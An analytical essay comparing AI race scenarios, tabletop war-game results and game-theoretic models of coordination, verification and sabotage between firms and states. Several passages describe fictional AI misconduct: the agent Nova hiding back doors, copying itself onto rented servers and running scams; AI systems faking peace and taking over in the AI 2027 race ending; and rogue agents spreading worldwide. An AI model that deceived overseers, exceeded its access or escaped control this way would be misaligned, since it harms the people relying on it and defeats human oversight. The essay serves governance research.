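By mid-2027, three American companies have roughly 85 per cent of the world market for advanced AI. Europe is 12 to 18 months behind despite heavy spending. Export controls on chips hold China back, and it invests heavily but doesn't start an all-out race, because AI agents are not yet decisive in war.

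In one ending, "The Agent Economy", AI agents do an estimated 40 per cent of all cognitive work in the American economy by 2029, and the gains go mainly to people who own capital. In the other, "Silicon Blackmail", the European Union tries to tighten its rules on data. The three companies warn that they may have to reduce their service or leave, and the EU weakens the rules. When several American states propose audits of AI used in hiring and lending, the companies threaten to stop operating there and offer to expand in friendlier states. Each state would prefer stricter rules if the others adopted them too, but none wants to be the first to adopt them.

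In "Big AI", regulators fail to coordinate. No AI system schemes against anyone, and the companies' executives may sincerely believe that the rules would do harm. I find this the more ordinary danger. But a company that withdrew from Europe would lose a great deal of revenue, so its threat to leave is credible only if European customers have no alternative supplier, as "Big AI" assumes.

"The Plateau" shows weak coordination when control of AI is dispersed. In one of its endings, "Decentralised Mayhem", a company releases a capable open-weight model with safeguards against misuse, and a research collective breaks them in December 2027. Criminals use the unrestricted versions for a wave of automated hacking. The United States, the EU and China then hastily pass matching laws against publishing large models, but they act several months too late to prevent the damage, and nobody can recall the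 copies already online.

### When governments do agree

The AI Futures Project has since written a contrasting scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown. Özcan and colleagues describe a similar possibility in "Diplomacy", where a frightening but fairly harmless accident starts the process.

In September 2027, a company called FrontierAI releases an agent named Nova after government testers give conditional approval. Months earlier, while helping engineers with cybersecurity, Nova had hidden back doors in the company's systems. A user keeps telling it to make fast profits by trading cryptocurrency. Nova finds one of the back doors, copies itself to rented servers and starts running scams. It makes about $140,000 before the company and the American military's cyber command shut it down.

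The accident changes politics more than any research paper had. Governments pool money for alignment research at a summit in Washington in early 2028, and the American and Chinese leaders set up a hotline, but work on more capable systems resumes. In February 2029, the most cautious American company announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe to release. It asks both governments to ban models above a certain capability, including those that companies use only internally. The two leaders agree only to restrict public releases of more capable models and ban large open-source ones, and both countries continue development in private.

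This compromise can be verified because a public release is hard to hide. But it covers only public releases, so it doesn't limit development, the most dangerous part of the race. Coordination on development is still weak at this point, in the sense used here, even though the two governments have a formal agreement.

A binding treaty follows only in the ending called "Licensed Utopia". In October 2029, FrontierAI finds a way to detect deception inside a model, and six months later researchers announce a solution to scheming. By late 2031, the United States, China, the EU and dozens of other countries have signed a treaty that requires licences, audits and on-site inspections for advanced AI. The treaty spreads the solution and shares out the profits, but it comes too late to give researchers more time to solve scheming, the hardest safety problem. In the other ending, "Unstable Pause", alignment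 research falls far behind. AI systems stop reasoning in readable text, and outside researchers can't study the newest models because the agreement keeps them off the market.

The main objection to any verified slowdown is that a government could cheat in a hidden data centre. *AI 2027* argues that AI research depends on computing power, so if both countries switched off their chips under inspection, a secret cluster with 5 per cent of the former computing power could do research only about 5 per cent as fast. It acknowledges that this would still favour the better cheat in the long run. An alternative is to fit chips with tamper-resistant devices that report what they are running. Large monitored data centres could then continue with safer research and stay ahead of any small secret one.

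The reply is good but weakens as AI improves. If AI makes research 50 times faster, a secret project running at 5 per cent of that speed still moves at two and a half times the ordinary human pace, while everyone else has stopped. Equal cheating would also favour the United States, whose companies own about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power in the story, against China's 10 per cent. If each side hid a twentieth of its chips, the American secret project would be seven times the size of the Chinese one. Both problems are smaller if the agreement comes before AI has taken over most of the research, but at that stage neither government has had the kind of scare that produces agreement in "Diplomacy".

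### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Start of takeoff | Who leads, and by how much | What governments do | What ends the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | March 2027 | OpenBrain, two to three months ahead of China in late 2027 | China pools its resources and steals a model; the United States refuses a pause | The AI systems make a sham peace in 2029 and take over in 2030 |
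| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | March 2027 | China draws level in December 2027; OpenBrain then regains a narrow lead | The United States merges its leading AI projects; talks with China fail | The AI systems negotiate a treaty in July 2028 |
| "Take-Off", Government Office for Science | By 2030 | A few firms and countries | They compete and cooperate little; any British response is left out | The scenario runs only to 2030 |
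| "Big AI", Özcan and colleagues | None | Three American firms with about 85 per cent of the market; Europe is 12 to 18 months behind | The United States limits chip exports; in one ending, regulators back down | Market dominance, without an all-out race between states |
| "Diplomacy", Özcan and colleagues | About 2029 | American companies, with China close enough to worry them | They fund safety research together and restrict public releases | A licensing treaty by late 2031, in one of two endings |
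| "The New '90s", RAND | Left open | The United States, while others trail | Development is centralised | American advantage |

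## What do people do when they act out these scenarios?

In a tabletop exercise, players make the kinds of decisions that *AI 2027* scripts, such as how the committee votes and which offers the President refuses. In the series of exercises with the most detailed public account, players usually raced and tried to make a deal too late, partly because of the rules.

### How an exercise runs

In 2018, researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the game's rules and draws lessons from 43 games. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent.

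Each turn represents two years. A team writes up to two policy actions in its own words, such as blockading Taiwan's chip exports, and divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances depend on others. All teams commit to their moves before seeing each other's, and they can keep a move secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, using judgement, dice and each team's scores for money and for soft, hard and cyber power.

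Transformative AI is at the top of the technology tree. When a team deploys it, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe. If several teams reach it on the last turn, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system makes the game end badly. If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, one deployment ends well 80 per cent of the time, but three deployments end well only about half the time (0.8^3 = 0.51). This may be a fair model of the danger, but the designers chose it before anyone played the game.

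In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, by contrast, all the players are on the same side, as members of the committee of senior officials that advises the American President on national security. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the format. A facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss courses of action and recommend one. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they reconsider. There is no winner, and notetakers record which judgements the advice depended on and which capabilities and plans the players wished they had.

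The *AI 2027* exercise starts in April 2027 in the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, that is the last period in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. The project has run over 30 exercises. "More than a dozen" of them informed the story, according to the page, while the scenario gives a more precise figure of 25.

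The Canadian event was a one-day workshop with no rival teams. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, held it in Ottawa in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report on it in *AI National Security Scenarios*. Participants read a background paper beforehand and discussed five possible futures.

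| Series | Runs | Length | People per run | Who took part | What the organisers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | 43, from 2020 to 2024 | About 4.5 hours on average | Usually 8–12 | In most games, chiefly people working in AI or training to | Four rival teams and rapid technical progress |
| *AI 2027* exercise (AI Futures Project) | Over 30 | 4 hours | 8–14 | Among others, AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists | Automated coding and a stolen model |
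| Day After AGI (Smith and colleagues) | 4 of this scenario | 2 hours | 10–16 | Current and former officials, analysts | A sudden crisis in today's political conditions |
| Ottawa workshop (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) | 1 | A day | About 30 | Security officials, AI researchers, industry | Five futures for 2030 |

RAND has run many more exercises than the four in the table. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in roughly the programme's first year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page now puts the total in the hundreds.

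### Races and late deals

In Intelligence Rising games where all research was public, the technology companies almost always ended up racing. Governments raced too in most games, by backing, funding or buying from companies. In a large minority of games, states competed directly with each other, which often required nationalising a company.

Negotiations tended to start near the end of the game, under time pressure, and usually failed to find terms that both governments could accept. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator could then ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and cheating was harder if the parties had worked on verification. Usually at least one party with substantial research capacity cheated anyway.

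In *AI 2027*, the party that is behind asks for a halt, but in quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, the party that was behind attacked, because its players feared that a rival with transformative AI would end their country's independence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a deal often has to guarantee each state's autonomy after one of them builds transformative AI, as well as limit what they build. They admit that nobody knows how to make such a guarantee binding on the winner. In around a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories, mainly for the computing power. Disruptions to the chip supply generally slowed AI development without stopping it.

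No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. Many players knew the arguments about AI risk well, and the company teams had often lectured governments on safety in earlier turns. Stopping was apparently easier while AGI was still some way off. Players sometimes paused before reaching it, and those games often avoided catastrophe.

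The AI Futures Project describes its results briefly, based on the organisers' impressions and without counts. Most runs end with superintelligence. Every run has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. Sometimes the governments barely react and the leading company ends up with the power. The description does not include how often players reached a deal.

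RAND's players disagreed about whether to race at all. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the same crisis. In the scenario, American intelligence first reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks the government for support.

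Participants often wanted public investment and looser energy rules for American AI companies, and saw opportunities to give them sensitive or even classified data. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold China back. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an entente with China. The published summary does not include the number of participants who took each view. Nobody played the Chinese government, so no one could accept or refuse the recommended entente.

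The Ottawa recommendations leaned much further towards cooperation. They included arms control between the leading AI powers and a halt to AGI everywhere until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable. If the United States and China would not cooperate, other governments were to draft agreements that the two could join later. Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that the report does not necessarily reflect every participant's view. Recommending that the race stop is also easier for people whose country is not one of the two leading it.

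### What the players could not find out

In the Two Moonshots exercises, players first had to decide whether the technical claims were true, but they had no quick way to check the Chinese timetable or the American company's announcement. They also wanted to know whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Players who expected that it would favoured aggressive measures that required the government to cut short its normal procedures. As in RAND's 2024 exercises, players' advice also varied with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

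The Robot Insurgency scenario shows even more clearly how much a response can depend on one missing fact. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move on Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a coalition. If an AI system had acted on its own, they needed Chinese help at once to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China and work closely with it in the same week. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and have spread worldwide.

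A cooperative response depends partly on forensics, so the players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but did not know which ones those were, whether the government could do it, or how to coordinate with the companies that make and run them. Having nothing better, they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. Many players pointed out that the people best able to analyse a rogue model work for AI companies.

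In Intelligence Rising, teams usually lacked information because another team was hiding it. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events across the games, and the victims often found out only near the end. Teams also couldn't tell how much safety research their rivals had done, since publishing it might have revealed how capable the rivals' systems were. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that a military build-up could be less destabilising than a build-up of cyber power, perhaps because a military build-up is hard to hide. This suggests that some weapons make a deal harder mainly because rivals can't see them, which would be worth testing outside the game.

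### How much weight the results can bear

The *AI 2027* exercise starts with automated coding and a stolen model, so a run that ends in superintelligence mostly reflects the starting conditions the organisers chose. The exercise and the scenario also influenced each other, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The organisers of the Ottawa workshop picked futures that would bring out neglected risks, and three of the five contained superintelligence by 2030. The workshop's main conclusion, that governments should prepare for such systems, is therefore not surprising.

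Some apparent findings about politics also come from the game's rules. Governments in Intelligence Rising usually reacted too slowly. In the example that Gruetzemacher and colleagues give, global stability fell from its starting value of 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. But they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. They also made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, though real progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to their estimates.

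The choice of players also limits what these games can show. Teams playing China were generally at least as careful about safety as those playing the United States, and more careful than those playing companies. But most of the people playing China came from Europe or the United States, so the result shows how Westerners imagine Chinese leaders. Five of the games took place at conferences of effective altruists, a movement whose members are unusually concerned about AI risk. If such people still raced, other players might race harder, or they might treat the game less as a test of nerve.

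Compressing years into hours distorts the results, making cooperation harder in some ways and easier in others. Four turns cover eight years in an afternoon, so players have no time for the slow trust-building that the facilitators consider essential. But a player can also walk across the room and sign a treaty without asking a parliament. The last turn is especially artificial because anyone who cheats then faces no later retaliation, and a team that delays deployment may never find out what it built. This could explain much of the refusal to delay, whatever the players believed about safety.

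The evidence from Intelligence Rising also comes from the recollections of three people who helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They acknowledge that they filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games and regularly compared notes while the series was running. Terms such as "quite a few" and "usually" are therefore impressions, though a facilitator would probably remember a team that gave up a winning position for safety. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reported that the project "validates" alarm about runaway competition, which is too strong. The games make the alarm easier to understand, but they don't show how often real governments would behave this way.

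RAND defends its exercises on grounds other than prediction. Smith and colleagues expect American AI policy to develop mostly through crises, because the effects of AGI are too uncertain to legislate for in advance. If so, it helps to learn beforehand what officials will ask for. Suppose a former deputy secretary cannot name the office that would switch off a city's delivery robots. Anyone can then check whether that office exists, and the answer is useful either way, even if the robots never need to be switched off. The check is necessary because players come unprepared, while a real official would have staff to ask.

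This argument is stronger when the players have done the job. According to the published breakdown, 17 of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency runs were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts. Exercises published in 2026 drew more heavily on people in government. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of one crisis, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants in total. Both deal with misuse and accidents more than with takeoff.

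Repeating a crisis with new participants shows whether a reaction depends on who takes part. To find out what would change that reaction, organisers would have to vary one condition at a time. For example, they could give half the groups a reliable way to inspect Chinese data centres and compare how many in each half recommend an entente.

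## Which institutional failures do the scenarios assume?

Many players in Intelligence Rising raced because they feared what a rival would do with a lead and had no good way to check the rival's progress. Such distrust is only part of what goes wrong in the scenarios. The full plot of *AI 2027* depends on seven failures by firms and governments, and the other scenarios share some of them.

### What each failure does in the plot

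The scenarios assume that rival firms cannot commit to slowing down. An executive may want a pause and still refuse one, because competitors that don't join it would gain the lead. Safety teams in the scenarios lose arguments because nobody can promise that a rival will stop too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

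Rival states have the same problem, and they cannot verify each other's restraint either. This is one reason the diplomats in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* agree on nothing. According to the London think tank Chatham House, the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by an enforceable treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights and training processes.

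Governments also learn late what firms have built. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that serious risks can arise during training or internal use. For example, someone could steal the weights, or the model could speed up research so much that people can no longer follow it. A law that applies only when a company releases a product would not cover these risks. In the scenarios, officials therefore face their first serious decision when the system is already doing the research and stopping it means giving up progress they can see.

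In the scenarios, security fails and a rival steals a model. The theft matters mostly because it shortens the leader's lead, leaving less time for safety. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that firms may be unable to keep out a determined state without government help. If so, the security failure results partly from governments learning about models late, since they can't help protect a model they don't know about.

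A handful of people then decide without an outside check. In *AI 2027*, one changed vote would have tied the committee, which includes people from the company whose model is in question. For a government-run project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a new model. The board's members could still be wrong, but they would not be judging their own work.

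Other countries have no say, which removes the most natural supporters of a slowdown. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as the two leading powers and would gain much less from a victory. According to Chatham House, they are weak partly because those that need American or Chinese technology are reluctant to demand strict rules, for fear of losing access to it.

Finally, the scenarios assume that warnings do not change policy enough. The fictional officials respond to the theft and the leaked memo, but each response is too small for the problem. Chatham House expects lasting international rules only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly more damaging politically than coordinating. The outcome may then depend on whether a frightening but survivable crisis comes before takeoff. In "Diplomacy", the runaway agent Nova causes such a crisis.

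Not every scenario assumes all seven failures. In "Big AI", for instance, the trouble comes from regulators who don't act together, and nobody steals a decisive model. The first two failures are the most basic, because if firms and states could make credible promises, a stolen model or a badly informed minister would be much less dangerous.

### A race between two players

A two-player game shows what makes such promises believable. Each player, which could be a firm or a state, chooses whether to slow down or race. The payoffs are illustrative, and player A's comes first in each cell.

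| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both slowed. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

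Now suppose the players agree to slow down and watch each other. If one of them cheats, the other finds out in time with probability *d* and starts racing too, which leaves the cheater with 1. Otherwise the cheater gets 4. Cheating therefore pays

*d* × 1 + (1 − *d*) × 4 = 4 − 3*d*,

while keeping the agreement pays 3. Restraint is stable if 3 is at least 4 − 3*d*, which means that *d* must be at least 1/3. So inspections can be far from perfect and still work. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the prize, though. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, *d* would have to be at least 7/9, or about 78 per cent.

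Mutual racing remains stable too. A player that slows down while the other races gets 1 if it notices in time and joins the race, and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of *d*, whereas a player that races from the start gets 1. So good inspection makes an agreement possible but doesn't bring one about.

A higher *d* reduces how much the players have to trust each other. If A thinks that B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is at least as good for A as racing when *p* is at least (1 − *d*)/(2*d*). A has to be at least 75 per cent sure that B will slow down when *d* is 0.4, but only 12.5 per cent sure when *d* is 0.8.

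### Catching a cheater in time

The probability *d* is the chance that someone notices the cheating, a government believes the report, and that government acts before the cheater's lead becomes decisive. If each step succeeds 70 per cent of the time, *d* is 0.7^3, or about 0.34, which is barely above the threshold. An agreement can therefore fail even with good inspectors, if the cheating is discovered too late or a government ignores the warning.

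A faster takeoff lowers *d* because it leaves less time for all of this. Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each month of finding a secret project. If the project needs 12 months to gain a decisive lead, they have a 72 per cent chance of finding it in time (1 − 0.9^12). If it needs three months, the chance is 27 per cent, and the agreement fails even though the inspectors are equally good.

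*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that the available time can also shrink during a pause that both sides respect. In the model, the leader and the follower stop improving their AI but keep installing chips, and computing power doubles every six months. The longer the pause lasts, the faster either could advance if it broke the agreement. The follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, but less than six months after two years.

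As that time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. The agreement lasts 25.5 months if both sides also do safety research that the other can verify, and 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start.

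None of those periods is close to the five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the project calls a recommendation, not a prediction. The comparison is weak evidence, since Gan assumed the payoffs and took several other inputs from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The logic is more useful than the dates. If research is paused while the stock of chips grows, cheating becomes more tempting every month, so negotiators would have good reason to limit chips as well.

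The same model weakens a popular argument against pausing alone. When the leader pauses, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less and less to copy. Gan puts the copied share at 81 per cent, but that figure follows from the six-month and 12-month inputs, and nobody has measured it. With as much computing power as the leader, the follower would catch up in 4.4 months.

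### What inspectors would look for

Verification has to establish whether a government uses its declared data centres only as agreed and whether it has undeclared ones. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check. Frontier AI requires it, governments can control the movement of chips, and manufacturers can build monitoring into them.

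Counting chips becomes less useful as algorithms improve, because developers can do more with fewer chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in 2025, therefore restricts some research as well. It presents its terms as technically sufficient if governments adopted them today, but acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses the harder problem of how inspectors could tell that nobody is doing the forbidden research. A new training idea can fit in a notebook, so inspectors would have to watch people and projects as well as buildings.

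Researchers differ on how far verification could go. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, considers it workable for some international agreements, but expects serious political trouble over mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons. Investment now could also make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. The largest gap in knowledge is probably about hidden projects. *Additional Research for Plan A*, a companion to *AI 2040*, reports that members of the team had different intuitions about them and that substantial uncertainty remains. Since *d* is the chance of catching a hidden project, nobody can yet say with confidence whether a real agreement would be above or below the threshold.

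### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety each of *n* teams gives up to win a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

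A success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each additional win is worth *se* to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

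*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ/(*en*) is more than 1, the team is completely safe. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams (*n*) and their enmity (*e*). It falls as μ grows, because skill then matters more than recklessness.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *e* at 1 and μ at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

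| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous here because a leader who sees a close rival cuts its precautions. When all capabilities are public and the best team leads by Δ, its safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead means few precautions. OpenBrain's committee is in the same position when it hears that China is right behind.

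There are exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

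Information is harmful in this model because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and cannot make a deal, so all they learn about a rival is how close it is. In the two-player game, inspection makes restraint possible because players who have agreed to slow down can use information to catch cheats. Telling rivals about each other's progress before any agreement exists could therefore make a race worse, although the same openness would be essential afterwards.

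*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which two people raced each other. Unsafe moves brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but made a setback more likely for a player who won or tied. The paper reports that falling behind drove unsafe choices. However, a setback affected only the player who had it. A real disaster would also hit the rival, and people might behave differently if they knew that.

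Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how competition between firms affects the speed of AI development and the risk of catastrophe. In the paper's scenario, three competing labs go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on how much computing power goes to research, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If only one lab adopts the limit, the others slow down only slightly, and most of the benefit is lost.

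The difference arises because each lab bears only part of the risk it creates and wants the commercial prize for finishing first. The prize accounts for about 65 per cent of the gap in risk on average. But Gan assumed that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The model therefore shows what kind of incentive would explain a race that fast, but not that real firms have it.

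In the model, sharing research could stop the race. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry. Actual labs publish late and withhold much of their research, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. The model also suggests that safety audits alone would not slow anyone down, because a firm that passes an audit still gains just as much from moving fast.

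### When restraint is in a player's own interest

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development meets five conditions that together make a coordination failure very hard to escape. There are several independent players, each one's choice harms the others, each does better by racing whatever the others do, all would be better off if everyone held back, and enforcement is difficult. Dasdan also calculates an index that rates AI as orders of magnitude harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons. That precision is hard to take seriously in a preliminary paper, but the list of conditions helps to locate the disagreement, because critics of the race story mostly deny that racing is always the better choice.

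Racing may not be worthwhile if the winner could lose control of what it builds. Suppose that a player who races alone in the two-player game loses control with probability *q* and then gets nothing. Racing alone is then worth 4 × (1 − *q*) points on average. If *q* is at least 1/4, that is no more than the 3 points for mutual restraint, so neither player gains by cheating, even without inspections.

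*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies the same idea over time. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research moves at a constant speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the better AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β.

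If the risk is constant while AI is ahead of safety, the results depend on how the disaster rate compares with two boundaries, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, these are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, firms cannot sustain restraint. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, all-out racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by pausing for a while even if its rival never stops. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, making restraint easier.

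These results assume that each firm sees what the other has built. Firms often use a model internally before they release it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a rival can see a new capability. At moderate risk, restraint survives only if the delay is short, while at high enough risk it survives any delay. But with the delay, mutual racing is a possible outcome at every level of risk, much as it is in the simple game at almost every value of *d*.

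Fear of losing control is therefore a reason for restraint even among self-interested players, but they have to share it. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model agree about the size of the risk, whereas in the race ending of *AI 2027* the Chinese leader is frightened and the American President is not. A government that puts the chance of losing control at 5 per cent will still want to race against one that puts it at 50.

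In *Racing to Ruin*, the outcome also depends on how strongly each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. When suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster. When it is moderate, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first. An inspection system only slightly better than the present one may therefore tempt both sides to wait.

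### Does the winner take all?

The incentive to race also depends on how much winning is worth. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Other analysts they cite expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If racing alone were worth 2.5 points instead of 4, neither player would want to break an agreement, even without inspectors. If the player left behind could also copy enough to get 1.5 points instead of 0, it would do better by holding back than by joining the race.

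The scenarios assume both that models are easy to steal and that a short lead can be decisive. These assumptions are in some tension, because no lead lasts long if spies can regularly take the best model. *AI 2027* avoids the contradiction by having China steal one important model and then speeding up progress so much that a two-month lead matters. If progress were slower, theft would make winning the race less valuable.

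Even if the prize for winning an AI race is small, leaders will act on what they believe it to be. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were unfounded. AI systems are also much harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each conclude that they were ahead. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race, like earlier arms races, risks defeat by a rival and war between the powers, and that it also risks people losing control of AI altogether. Better evidence that the prize is small would help only if leaders saw it and believed it.

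### Threats of sabotage

Some strategists think states could restrain each other without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state would try to gain dominance through AI, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a similar arrangement as one of four possible responses to advanced AI.

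In the two-player game, sabotage makes cheating less attractive. If a player who catches a cheater can wreck its data centres and leave it with 0 instead of 1, the expected payoff from cheating is 4 × (1 − *d*), and restraint is stable once *d* is at least 1/4. In theory, a threat of war would deter cheating even more. If war left each side with −5, the expected payoff from cheating would be 4 − 9*d*, and a *d* of 1/9 would be enough. But a government that caught a cheater would then have to choose between −5 from war and 1 from joining the race, so the cheater may reasonably doubt that it would choose war.

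Barnett and Scher note that the arrangement also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but open enough for rival states to see their progress and damage them. Frontier training now takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes it fairly easy to find and disrupt, but that could change. In *AI 2027*, China's isolated main site already blunts American cyberattacks. Better security at AI companies would prevent thefts of their models but also weaken this kind of deterrence.

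Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under threats of sabotage as high and the risk of losing control as medium. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction the likely result of the present course, and they want governments to build the technical and legal means to halt AI development before deciding whether to use them. Their point about stability doesn't depend on that preference. A state that saw a rival close to success might attack early because it expected to be unable to attack later. Sabotage is a poor substitute for negotiations, though it could buy time for them.

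### What would count against each failure

A scenario's assumptions about institutions are useful only if some observation could show that they are wrong. For each failure, the table gives one such observation and weaker evidence that people might mistake for it.

| Assumed failure | What would count against it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rival firms cannot commit to slowing | Leading rivals sign a limit on the pace of research, with outside checks and penalties, and keep to it when one of them could take the lead by breaking it | One firm pauses briefly, or several promise safety audits |
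| Rival states cannot verify restraint | Each side hides a test project from the other's inspectors, and they find it within weeks | A hotline, a dialogue or a joint statement |
| Governments learn late | Officials receive test results for the best internal models before firms use them for AI research | A briefing shortly before public release |
| Models are easy to steal | Expert teams with a state's resources try repeatedly to take the weights and fail | No reported thefts |
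| A few people decide without outside checks | An independent body stops or delays internal use of a model against the company's wishes | An advisory board objects and the company goes ahead |
| Other countries have no say | A third country, or a group of them, obtains a change in how the leading firms develop AI | A company adapts a product to local law |
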